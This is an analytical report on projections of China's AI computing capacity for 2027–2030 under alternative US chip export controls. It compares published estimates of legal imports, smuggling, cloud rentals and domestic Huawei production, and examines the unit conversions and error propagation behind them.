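# Projections of China's AI Compute Stock Under Alternative US Export Controls, 2027–2030

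## What is being projected, and which export rules are in play

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies and China's military can use to build and run AI systems. It has repeatedly tightened and loosened the restrictions, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Analysts in research groups and consultancies project how much AI computing power China will own, or be able to use, in each year up to 2030, and how much that depends on US policy. Their figures differ a good deal, partly because they assume different policies and count different things.

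### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. To train the model or get an answer from it, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers many times. Most of these operations can run at the same time, so an AI chip, which performs thousands at once, finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, of which the American company Nvidia had sold about half. The US rules mostly concern Nvidia's products: the H20, H100 and H200 of its Hopper generation, and newer Blackwell chips such as the B300. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, must rely on a separate manufacturing chain.

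Training means adjusting a model's parameters while running huge amounts of data through it. At its theoretical peak, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the short, imprecise numbers that much AI work now uses. A hypothetical training run of 10^27 operations would take one H100 16,000 years at that speed. A cluster of 100,000 would need about two months, or nearly five months at a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed. Running a finished model (inference) takes far fewer operations per answer, but users request a great many answers. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026.

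A chip also has to read the parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. They are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor, and the chip's memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can read from those stacks. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each about as long as a short word, and the chip reads all the parameters in use for every new token. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle almost all the time, and only faster memory would speed up the answer.

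Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that they share each pass through the memory. On these simplified figures, an H100 must serve about 300 users at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. Training processes so much text at a time that arithmetic is usually the limit, along with the links that carry results between chips. HBM also affects chip supply, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the tightest constraint on world chip production in late 2025.

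### Adding unlike chips together

Forecasters usually measure AI compute in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's public database of estimates, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

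The calculation uses "dense" operations, which is a common source of error. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for both the H100 and the H200, but that figure assumes the chip can skip certain zeros, and the dense figure is half as large. The table gives dense speeds for the main versions of the four chips. The H20 and B300 rows use Nvidia's published figures, rounded for the B300.

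| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| B300 | about 4,500 | about 2.3 | 288 | about 8 | 1,800 |

This unit rates the H100 and H200 equally, although the H200 holds three-quarters more data and reads it over 40 percent faster. The problem is worse for the H20. Nvidia designed that chip for China when US limits were based on arithmetic speed, so the company reduced arithmetic speed and kept the memory fast. In the 70-billion-parameter example, an H20 would answer a single user slightly faster than an H100, but it would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with 300 for the H100. A value of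 0.15 H100e is therefore about right for training and heavily loaded servers, but much too low for lighter inference.

Epoch AI accepts that H100e is an imperfect proxy, and its later work suggests how imperfect. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured the world's capacity to run AI agents with an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. H100e also leaves out software. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) judge that the H200 keeps an advantage over Huawei's Ascend chips in mature software, networking across large clusters and performance per watt. An H100e of Ascend chips is therefore probably worth less in practice than an H100e of Nvidia chips, though Tang and Tran add that the difference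 narrows where engineers have closely tuned the whole Chinese system.

Some forecasts use B300-equivalents instead, and converting them to H100e at the wrong rate gives a figure that is off by a factor of about three. The rate depends on numerical precision because the B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 has no special hardware. One B300 equals about 2.3 H100e on 8-bit numbers and about 7 when both chips process 4-bit numbers as fast as each can.

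### Stock, additions and access

A country's compute stock is the total performance of the working AI chips located there or owned by it on a given date. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, and if no chips were retired, chips added in the latest year would make up 60 percent of the stock, and chips added in the latest two years 84 percent. The export rules for 2029 and 2030 have not been written yet, but if China's supply grows at a similar pace, chips it obtains in those two years will make up most of its stock at the end of 2030.

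Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because, by the same arithmetic, old chips make up little of such a fast-growing total. Its totals include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. A chip may also stay in the stock long after the leading laboratories have switched to newer ones. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* puts the useful life of earlier generations in frontier training, meaning the largest runs of the day, at roughly four years.

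Accessible compute is the stock plus the chips that a country's firms rent abroad and use by remote access. The distinction between stock and accessible compute matters most for the compute gap, which is US compute divided by Chinese compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap by location is therefore about seven, which doesn't credit China with the chips its firms rent elsewhere. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the installed base in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so its ratios measure a different gap.

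Some published shares measure neither. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives US firms 96 percent of world compute capacity in late 2025, but it credits each chip to the company that designed it, so an Nvidia chip in a Beijing data center counts as American.

### US rules since 2022

The main steps, in order:

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
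- October 2023: Washington tightened the rules to close technical gaps. It also extended its equipment controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargo, as the trade-law note *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records. Nvidia then brought out the H20 to fit within the new limits.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration halted H20 exports, and three months later assured Nvidia that it could resume them, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
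- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Tang and Tran put the H20, until then the strongest chip Chinese firms could legally buy, at about a sixth of the H200's power.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department's export-control office made the decision formal in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review applications for H200-class chips case by case, under conditions on volume, security and use, where they had previously presumed denial.
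- May 2026: The same office confirmed that its 2023 license requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- November 2026: An interim final rule, in force since November 19, put large rentals of advanced chips to Chinese firms under license, with a threshold that works out at about 760 H100s. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered users, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

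Congress is considering four more bills. By mid-2026, according to American Action Forum, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write authority over cloud rentals into law, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the Chip Security Act, which would require better tracking of chips after sale. The MATCH Act would close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt similar controls, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on high-end chip exports into law. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Republican Representative Michael McCaul expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress, Tao reports. White House adviser Kevin Hassett has said that the administration will tighten controls if it confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China.

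### Beijing's own restrictions

Chips that the US licenses for export may still not reach Chinese data centers, because Beijing discourages its companies from buying American. When Washington reopened H20 sales in 2025, Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told AI companies to avoid the chip. They then kept out the H200 too. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) offers several reasons, including that Beijing puts a domestic chip industry ahead of better models in the short run and expects Washington to withdraw any chip on which Chinese firms come to depend. The H20 episode makes the second reason plausible. The companies want more Nvidia chips, and some of them compete with Huawei and would rather not depend on it.

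Brookings overstated the case in June 2026 when it concluded that US firms had lost the Chinese market for good. In August, Beijing admitted the first H200s under its own import licenses, though most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

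According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law these chips are already in China. They are equivalent to about 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100e made up roughly a third of China's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. Counting the Hong Kong chips therefore noticeably changes a projection's starting point.

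### The settings that projections vary

A baseline projection assumes that current trends and rules continue. In December 2026 it is hard to say what that means, because the January 2026 rule still allows H200 sales, though Nvidia has stopped those sales, and the rental rule is only weeks old. Most of the interest is in scenarios that depart from the baseline.

One departure is stricter controls, which can mean an end to H200 licenses, firm enforcement against rentals, or tighter limits on the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers import. Another is renewed sales of the H20 or H200, which would require consent from both Beijing and Washington. A third is a domestic manufacturing breakthrough that lets Chinese factories produce far more working chips or HBM than present trends imply. US policy affects the odds of that mainly through equipment controls. Smuggling may also grow or shrink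 with enforcement. Even its past scale is uncertain, with Epoch AI's estimates through the end of 2025 ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

The more useful projections combine these settings. Rhodium Group, for example, pairs strict enforcement on rentals, smuggling and H200 licenses with a weak expansion of Chinese chip production and then with a strong one. The effects do not simply add up, though. Tang and Tran point out that firms that lose access to rented chips may try harder to buy or smuggle them, while firms that can buy H200s freely have less reason to rent. A projection that closes one channel and holds the others fixed will probably overstate the effect of closing it.

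## Building a projection channel by channel

To project China's compute stock, analysts start from an estimate for one date and account for every way in which chips enter or leave:

stock at the end of a year = stock a year earlier − retirements + Chinese-made chips + legal imports + smuggled chips

Adding the chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries gives the wider total:

accessible compute = stock + chips rented abroad

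Every term has to be in the same unit, usually H100e. Retirements, domestic production and both kinds of import are amounts per year, while rentals are the number of chips under contract on a given date. A firm that rents 100,000 chips throughout 2027 and 2028 has 100,000 at the end of 2028, whereas a firm that buys 100,000 in each year has 200,000. If the US stopped all imports, China would keep the chips it already has and its stock would grow more slowly, but it could lose rented compute as soon as the contracts end.

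### Where each number comes from

Nvidia and AMD are public companies, so analysts can infer legal imports from their accounts. Nvidia's China-only models, such as the H800 and the H20, are easy to separate from the rest of its sales. For Chinese-made chips, analysts rely on company reports, share prospectuses and outside estimates of Huawei's output. They multiply the number of chips by the maker's stated speed, but it is unclear how much of that speed users get in practice.

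Analysts learn of smuggling from indictments and investigative journalism, and have to guess how much went undetected. For rentals, they search tender documents and news reports for data centers with Chinese tenants. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

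Most forecasters leave out chip retirements. This has made little difference for China so far, because the A100-generation chips it bought legally before October 2023 come to about 100,000 H100e by Zakaria's figures, less than 6 percent of the compute it owns. The omission would matter more if controls worked. If China added the same number of chips every year and each chip lasted five years, its true stock would stop growing after five years, while a projection without retirements would keep rising. Smuggled chips may also leave the stock sooner, since Nvidia won't service them.

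A forecaster who takes the stock from one source and rentals from another can also easily count some chips twice. A chip that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia counts toward China's stock if stock is defined by ownership, but analysts often classify it as remote access. Zakaria's remote-access category, for example, includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad.

### China's compute counted chip by chip

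Zakaria added up four channels. The figures run to about the end of 2025, but the counts for several small Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
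| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Excluding remote access, China's stock comes to about 1.8 million H100e. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. H20s make up nearly half of the legal imports. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. The count leaves out the H200 orders then waiting for approval.

For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100. There was no such estimate for 2025, so Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, repeated this 200,000 times, and recorded the spread of results. The median was 240,000 H100e until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth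 of Nvidia chips to China. Zakaria then raised the lower limit on smuggling, which increased the median by 30 percent, to 312,000. Zakaria's total for smuggling is about a third below the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The rental figure comes from a second simulation. Zakaria assigned ranges to known projects, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Among the known projects, a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, was the largest source of uncertainty. No evidence constrains the multiplier. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the rented total between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, and describes the lower limit as more likely if press reports are accurate.

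The low ends of the four channels add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have obtained the overall range by addition. That gives a true 90 percent range only if the estimates for all four channels are too high together or too low together. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, and the standard rule for combining them (add the squares of the distances from the central estimates, then take the square root) gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. Zakaria is more cautious than either range implies, and is confident only that the result is right within an order of magnitude.

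### The same total inferred from demand

A day later Nick Corvino published a companion article in the same newsletter, also under the title ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. Corvino cites Zakaria's total as about 2.7 million H100e, slightly below the published 2.8 million. Corvino's own total is 2.8 million, and the calculation has four steps:

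1. Serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item is business use through programming interfaces, at 50,000. Corvino scaled this from American usage, on the assumption that Chinese companies use about 40 percent as much. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e between them.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this work requires 431,000 H100e.
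3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half for likely underreporting, and scaled up to twenty laboratories and state bodies. If each training chip runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, China needs 128,000 H100e for training.
4. These two pools make about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that they are 20 percent of the whole fleet, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet running. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

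Corvino and Zakaria did not exchange results until both had finished, so neither steered toward the other's number. Their agreement still confirms very little, because almost any result Zakaria might plausibly have reached would have fallen within Corvino's range. Corvino's last step divides the running total by 20 percent, which multiplies it by five, and the 20 percent is based only on conversations and a commonly proposed range. Using 30 percent instead lowers the final total to 1.9 million H100e, and using 10 percent raises it to 5.6 million. Near 20 percent, each percentage point changes the total by about 140,000 H100e.

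Corvino also counts much of the idleness twice by dividing the 558,000 by 0.2. Corvino defines that 20 percent as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The compute in use at a given moment is 237,000 H100e for users plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training, and dividing that sum by 0.2 gives 1.4 million.

The two totals also may not measure the same thing. Corvino's is a fleet that China has purchased, while more than a third of Zakaria's is remote access. If Corvino's figure describes chips that China owns, the comparable figure from Zakaria is 1.8 million, and the two no longer match.

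A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that may offer a better check. According to the speech, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, where one petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops on 16-bit numbers and 1.98 on 8-bit numbers, so the official total equals 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic and 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit. The 16-bit total is close to Zakaria's count of owned chips, though it is unclear how many smuggled chips an official figure would include.

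A reasonable starting point is about 1.8 million H100e owned and 1 million rented around the end of 2025, with a range for the total at least as wide as 2.2 to 4.0 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a follow-up, gives 2.5 to 2.8 million as the joint result, but that range covers only the difference between central estimates and is far too narrow to use as a margin of error.

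### The Institute for Progress baseline

The most prominent baseline projection comes from *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published in October 2026. The institute expects China's accessible compute to grow from 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. According to the Russian news report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), this total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The institute expects foreign cloud rentals to grow from 1.0 million to 2.8 million H100e, and American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of the compute in 2027.

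A Korean news report by 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, adds the institute's estimates of current shares, about 24 percent through remote access and 22 percent from smuggled chips. But 24 percent of 4.6 million is 1.1 million, and the article puts rentals at 1.0 million. Rounding cannot explain the difference. The shares may refer to another date, or the article may have swapped them. Either way, each channel provides about a million H100e. The 46 percent dependence on Nvidia in the headline is the sum of the two shares, so it leaves out every chip that Nvidia sold to China legally.

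From these figures one can work out most of the breakdown by channel. The table takes all rented chips to be American designs.

| Channel | End of 2026 (million H100e) | End of 2027 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Smuggled | about 1.0 | about 2.9, together with legal imports |
| Chinese designs | about 2.6, together with legal imports | about 3.1 |
| Total accessible compute | 4.6 | 8.8 |
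| Of which China's own stock | 3.6 | 6.0 |

Rentals are by far the fastest-growing channel. They nearly triple within a year, while the total stock grows by two-thirds, and they supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China gains. This jump is a little surprising because Zakaria already put remote access at about a million H100e in the spring. Together, the two estimates imply that rentals stayed flat during 2026 and will then grow sharply in 2027. More likely, the institute was more cautious than Zakaria about how much Chinese firms already rented.

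정 notes that the institute assumes trends from before the November 2026 rule will continue. The rule came weeks after the projection and applies to rentals, the channel in which the institute expected the most growth. If rentals stayed at 1.0 million, China would have 7.0 million H100e at the end of 2027. With no rentals, it would have 6.0 million, still well above the 4.6 million of a year earlier. Both estimates hold the other channels fixed, so they probably overstate the loss.

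The institute also wants Washington to restrict rentals, smuggling and legal sales further, and its forecast of fast growth under existing rules supports that case. That is a reason to compare its numbers with others, though not to reject them. In ChinaTalk, Corvino estimates that China would need about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e at the end of 2026 if the work of serving users grew 2-fold, 5-fold or 10-fold, respectively. The institute's figure of 4.6 million is just below the lowest of these estimates, even though global AI use, measured in tokens, has been growing about 5-fold a year. If Chinese use grows as fast, either Chinese firms will get much more out of each chip or many users will go unserved. Demand alone is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China will get.

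### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who studies AI policy, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would make up about 60 percent of the total, and Huawei's Ascend chips from Chinese factories about 25 percent. The remaining 15 percent or so would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Chinese proxies. The forecast excludes rentals.

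In B300-equivalents, those shares are about 192,000 for the H200, 80,000 for domestic Ascends and 48,000 for smuggled and proxy-made chips. The interval is wide mostly because H200 imports depend on what Washington and Beijing decide. If H200 sales had failed completely and everything else had gone as expected, China would have acquired 128,000, a little under the bottom of the interval. Reaching the top would take 280,000 more than the central forecast. Doubling both domestic production and the supply of smuggled and proxy-made chips would add only 128,000, so additional H200 imports would have to make up most of the remainder.

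Memory is a smaller source of uncertainty in this forecast. Grunewald thinks China probably makes many processor dies, the bare silicon that does the calculating, but lacks the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn them all into finished AI chips. An unexpected supply of HBM would therefore raise output quickly. Grunewald expects domestic production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT produces more HBM.

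### Converting both forecasts to one unit

The institute's projection is in H100e and Grunewald's is in B300-equivalents, so comparing them requires a conversion. The table shows Grunewald's forecast on three bases, using the chip specifications given earlier.

| Basis of comparison | H100s per B300 | Central forecast (millions of H100s) | 90 percent interval (millions of H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
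| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.3 | 0.74 | 0.35 to 1.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 0.77 | 0.36 to 1.4 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 7 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.2 |

Subtracting Zakaria's stock of 1.8 million H100e from the institute's figure of 3.6 million for the end of 2026 implies that China added about 1.8 million during the year. Grunewald's forecast appears to agree if the 4-bit rate is used, since 1.8 million is then well inside the interval. With the 8-bit rate, the implied addition is more than twice the central forecast and above the top of the interval, a serious disagreement that anyone using the wrong rate would miss.

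The right rate for converting B300-equivalents to H100e is the one Grunewald used to express H200s and Ascends as B300-equivalents. The implied number of H200s is a rough check on that rate. At 2.3 H100e per B300, Grunewald's 60 percent share comes to about 440,000 H200s, and at 7 it comes to 1.3 million. The smaller number is more plausible for a first year of licensed sales, and H100e is by definition an 8-bit unit, so 2.3 is the better choice.

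The disagreement is therefore real, but part of it may come from subtracting one source's stock from another's. If the institute started from a larger stock than Zakaria's, the 2026 flow it had in mind was below 1.8 million. Part may also come from the roughly 600,000 H200s that AsiaOne reported in storage in Hong Kong. If they count as Chinese, they alone exceed the 440,000 that Grunewald expected. If they don't count until Beijing lets them onto the mainland, Chinese firms acquired far fewer than 440,000 H200s, and Grunewald's forecast was too high.

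For the chips China has, it matters a great deal whether one compares them by 8-bit arithmetic or by memory bandwidth. The two measures give similar results in the table only because the B300 happens to beat the H100 by almost the same factor on both. The 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic, but each reads memory about 1.2 times as fast as an H100, so by bandwidth they equal about 1.8 million. Changing the measure for the H20s alone would raise China's stock from 1.8 to 3.4 million and its accessible compute from 2.8 to 4.4 million. Likewise, Grunewald's 440,000 H200s would count as about 630,000 H100s by bandwidth. A multi-year forecast should keep to one measure, because a change of measure halfway would look like a change in supply.

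### How errors grow by 2030

An error in the starting stock matters less over time if the forecaster adds each year's new chips to that stock. If China had a million H100e more than Zakaria counted, every later total would be a million too low, but that million would be a shrinking share of a growing stock. If the forecaster instead multiplies the starting stock by a growth rate, the error grows at the same rate as the stock.

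Errors in the growth rate are much more serious. The institute's projection ends in 2027, with a growth factor of about 1.9 for that year. If growth continued at that pace for three more years, accessible compute would reach about 62 million H100e at the end of 2030. A factor of 1.6 would give 36 million, and a factor of 2.2 would give 94 million. Grunewald's interval for a single year runs from about half the central forecast to nearly twice it, so differences of this size in the growth rate are easily possible.

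The error in a multi-year total also depends on whether the same mistake repeats each year. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of smuggling could be off by 300,000 H100e in each of four years. Independent errors would partly cancel, making the likely error in the total about 600,000, but errors that all came from the same wrong guess about how much smuggling goes undetected would add up to 1.2 million. Most of the weak points in these estimates would repeat the same error each year, including the multiplier for undiscovered rentals and the stated speeds of Chinese chips.

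Errors in the stated chip speeds will matter more as domestic production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so Huawei's supply would grow by a factor more than six times Nvidia's over those two years. If Ascend chips are a fifth slower than stated, ChinaTalk's count of Huawei chips is too high by about 140,000 H100e. The same shortfall on a Huawei stock of 10 million H100e would be an error of 2 million.

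Policy causes a different kind of error, because a license decision can add or remove most of a year's imports at once. A forecast that averages over the possible decisions may describe an unlikely year. Grunewald's central figure has this problem because it lies between a year with large H200 imports and a year with almost none. Rhodium Group avoids it by projecting separate scenarios for different policies.

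## Chinese-made chips: yields, memory and a possible breakthrough

Chinese-designed chips make up about half of the compute China owns, by ChinaTalk's count. The US government doesn't license their sale, so forecasters have to estimate how many China can make.

An AI chip such as Huawei's Ascend 910C combines processor dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Every chip of a given model needs the same number of each, so the scarcer part limits output:

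working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

new compute = finished chips × performance per chip

A factory prints many dies at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and yield is the share of those dies that work. Some chips also fail during assembly, but the example below ignores that loss because it applies whichever part is scarce.

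### Why more working dies may add nothing

The 910C has two dies and eight HBM stacks. Based on the specifications in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), it performs about 76 percent as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, or roughly 0.76 H100e on paper. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 80 dies, 30 percent of the dies work, and the chipmaker can get 4 million HBM stacks a year.

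| Case | Chips the dies allow (millions a year) | Chips the memory allows (millions a year) | Finished chips (millions a year) | New compute (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% die yield, 4 million stacks | 1.44 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Die yield doubles to 60% | 2.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Memory doubles to 8 million stacks | 1.44 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Memory quadruples to 16 million stacks | 1.44 | 2.0 | 1.44 | 1.09 |

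Doubling the die yield adds no finished chips, because the factory already makes nearly three times as many dies as it has memory for. Doubling the memory supply doubles output. If the memory supply quadruples, dies become the scarce part, and a better die yield would then increase output.

The formula treats each year separately, but a chipmaker can keep its spare dies. In the first case, enough dies are left over each year for 940,000 more chips. If memory became plentiful after two such years, the company could temporarily finish more chips than its current die production allows.

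### How far memory limits Huawei

Huawei's dies come mainly from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Advanced wafers are those made with 7-nanometer-class processes or better. Nvidia last used a 7-nanometer-class process for the A100, released in 2020.

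Other estimates of SMIC's capacity are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for a much broader group of processes, 22 nanometers and below. It also reports a goal of raising 7- and 5-nanometer production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. SMIC's yields are also poor. In mid-2025 Blablová and Rahman put its 7-nanometer yield below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

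Even so, the supply of dies probably doesn't limit Huawei's output. With 80 dies per wafer and a 30 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 2.9 million 910Cs a year. SMIC also makes phone processors and AI chips for other Chinese designers, but Huawei could make a million 910Cs a year with about a third of those wafers.

Memory is much scarcer. In December 2024 the US banned the sale to China of HBM more advanced than HBM2E. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks from abroad before the ban and shortly after it, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected these to run out around the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

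Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 now looks too low. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips that year. If each chip needs eight memory stacks, Huawei would need 6 million, three times what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT. Unless Huawei missed its target by a wide margin, it must have had more old stock, smuggled memory or new Chinese memory than they allowed for.

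Huawei's earlier shipments are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, but it had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. Many of the chips that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese-made therefore probably contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. Rhodium Group notes that the November 2026 rule further restricts Chinese designers' access to foreign factories.

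### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Published forecasts all put Huawei's production of computing power at only a few percent of its American competitors', but they use different baselines.

| Forecast | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case (December 2025) | 0.8, 2 and 4 million chips in 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Nvidia | 5%, 4% and 2% |
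| Council on Foreign Relations, median case (December 2025) | 0.4, 1 and 2 million chips in the same years | Nvidia | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| Institute for Progress (by June 2026) | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 | All US production | 1–2% |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Not stated as a chip count | Nvidia | Under 4% in 2026 |

The first two rows come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). McGuire multiplied assumed numbers of chips by the performance in each company's published plans. In the aggressive case, Huawei's 2025 production is double the highest public estimates and then grows fivefold in two years. Huawei's share still falls, because Nvidia sells more chips each year and its new models are much faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2027.

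Huawei's move to a slower chip also reduces its share. The Ascend 950 delivers about half an H100's performance, according to Epoch AI, while the 910C delivers 0.76 of an H100's on paper. Doubling production from 2 to 4 million chips while replacing the remaining 910Cs with 950s therefore raises total output by only about 60 percent, from 1.26 million to 2 million H100e. McGuire sees the slower chip as a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful chips in quantity. The 910C's on-paper figure somewhat exaggerates the decline, since DeepSeek researchers found that the chip reached only 60 percent of an H100's performance in practice.

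McGuire did not derive these chip counts from the memory supply, and they look high compared with it. If a 950 needs eight stacks, the aggressive case would take 32 million stacks in 2027, about two and a half times as many as China had obtained from abroad in total. The median case would take 16 million. McGuire argues against selling the H200 to China on the grounds that Huawei is weak, so generous assumptions about Huawei make the argument stronger. They also make the aggressive case unsuitable as a central forecast.

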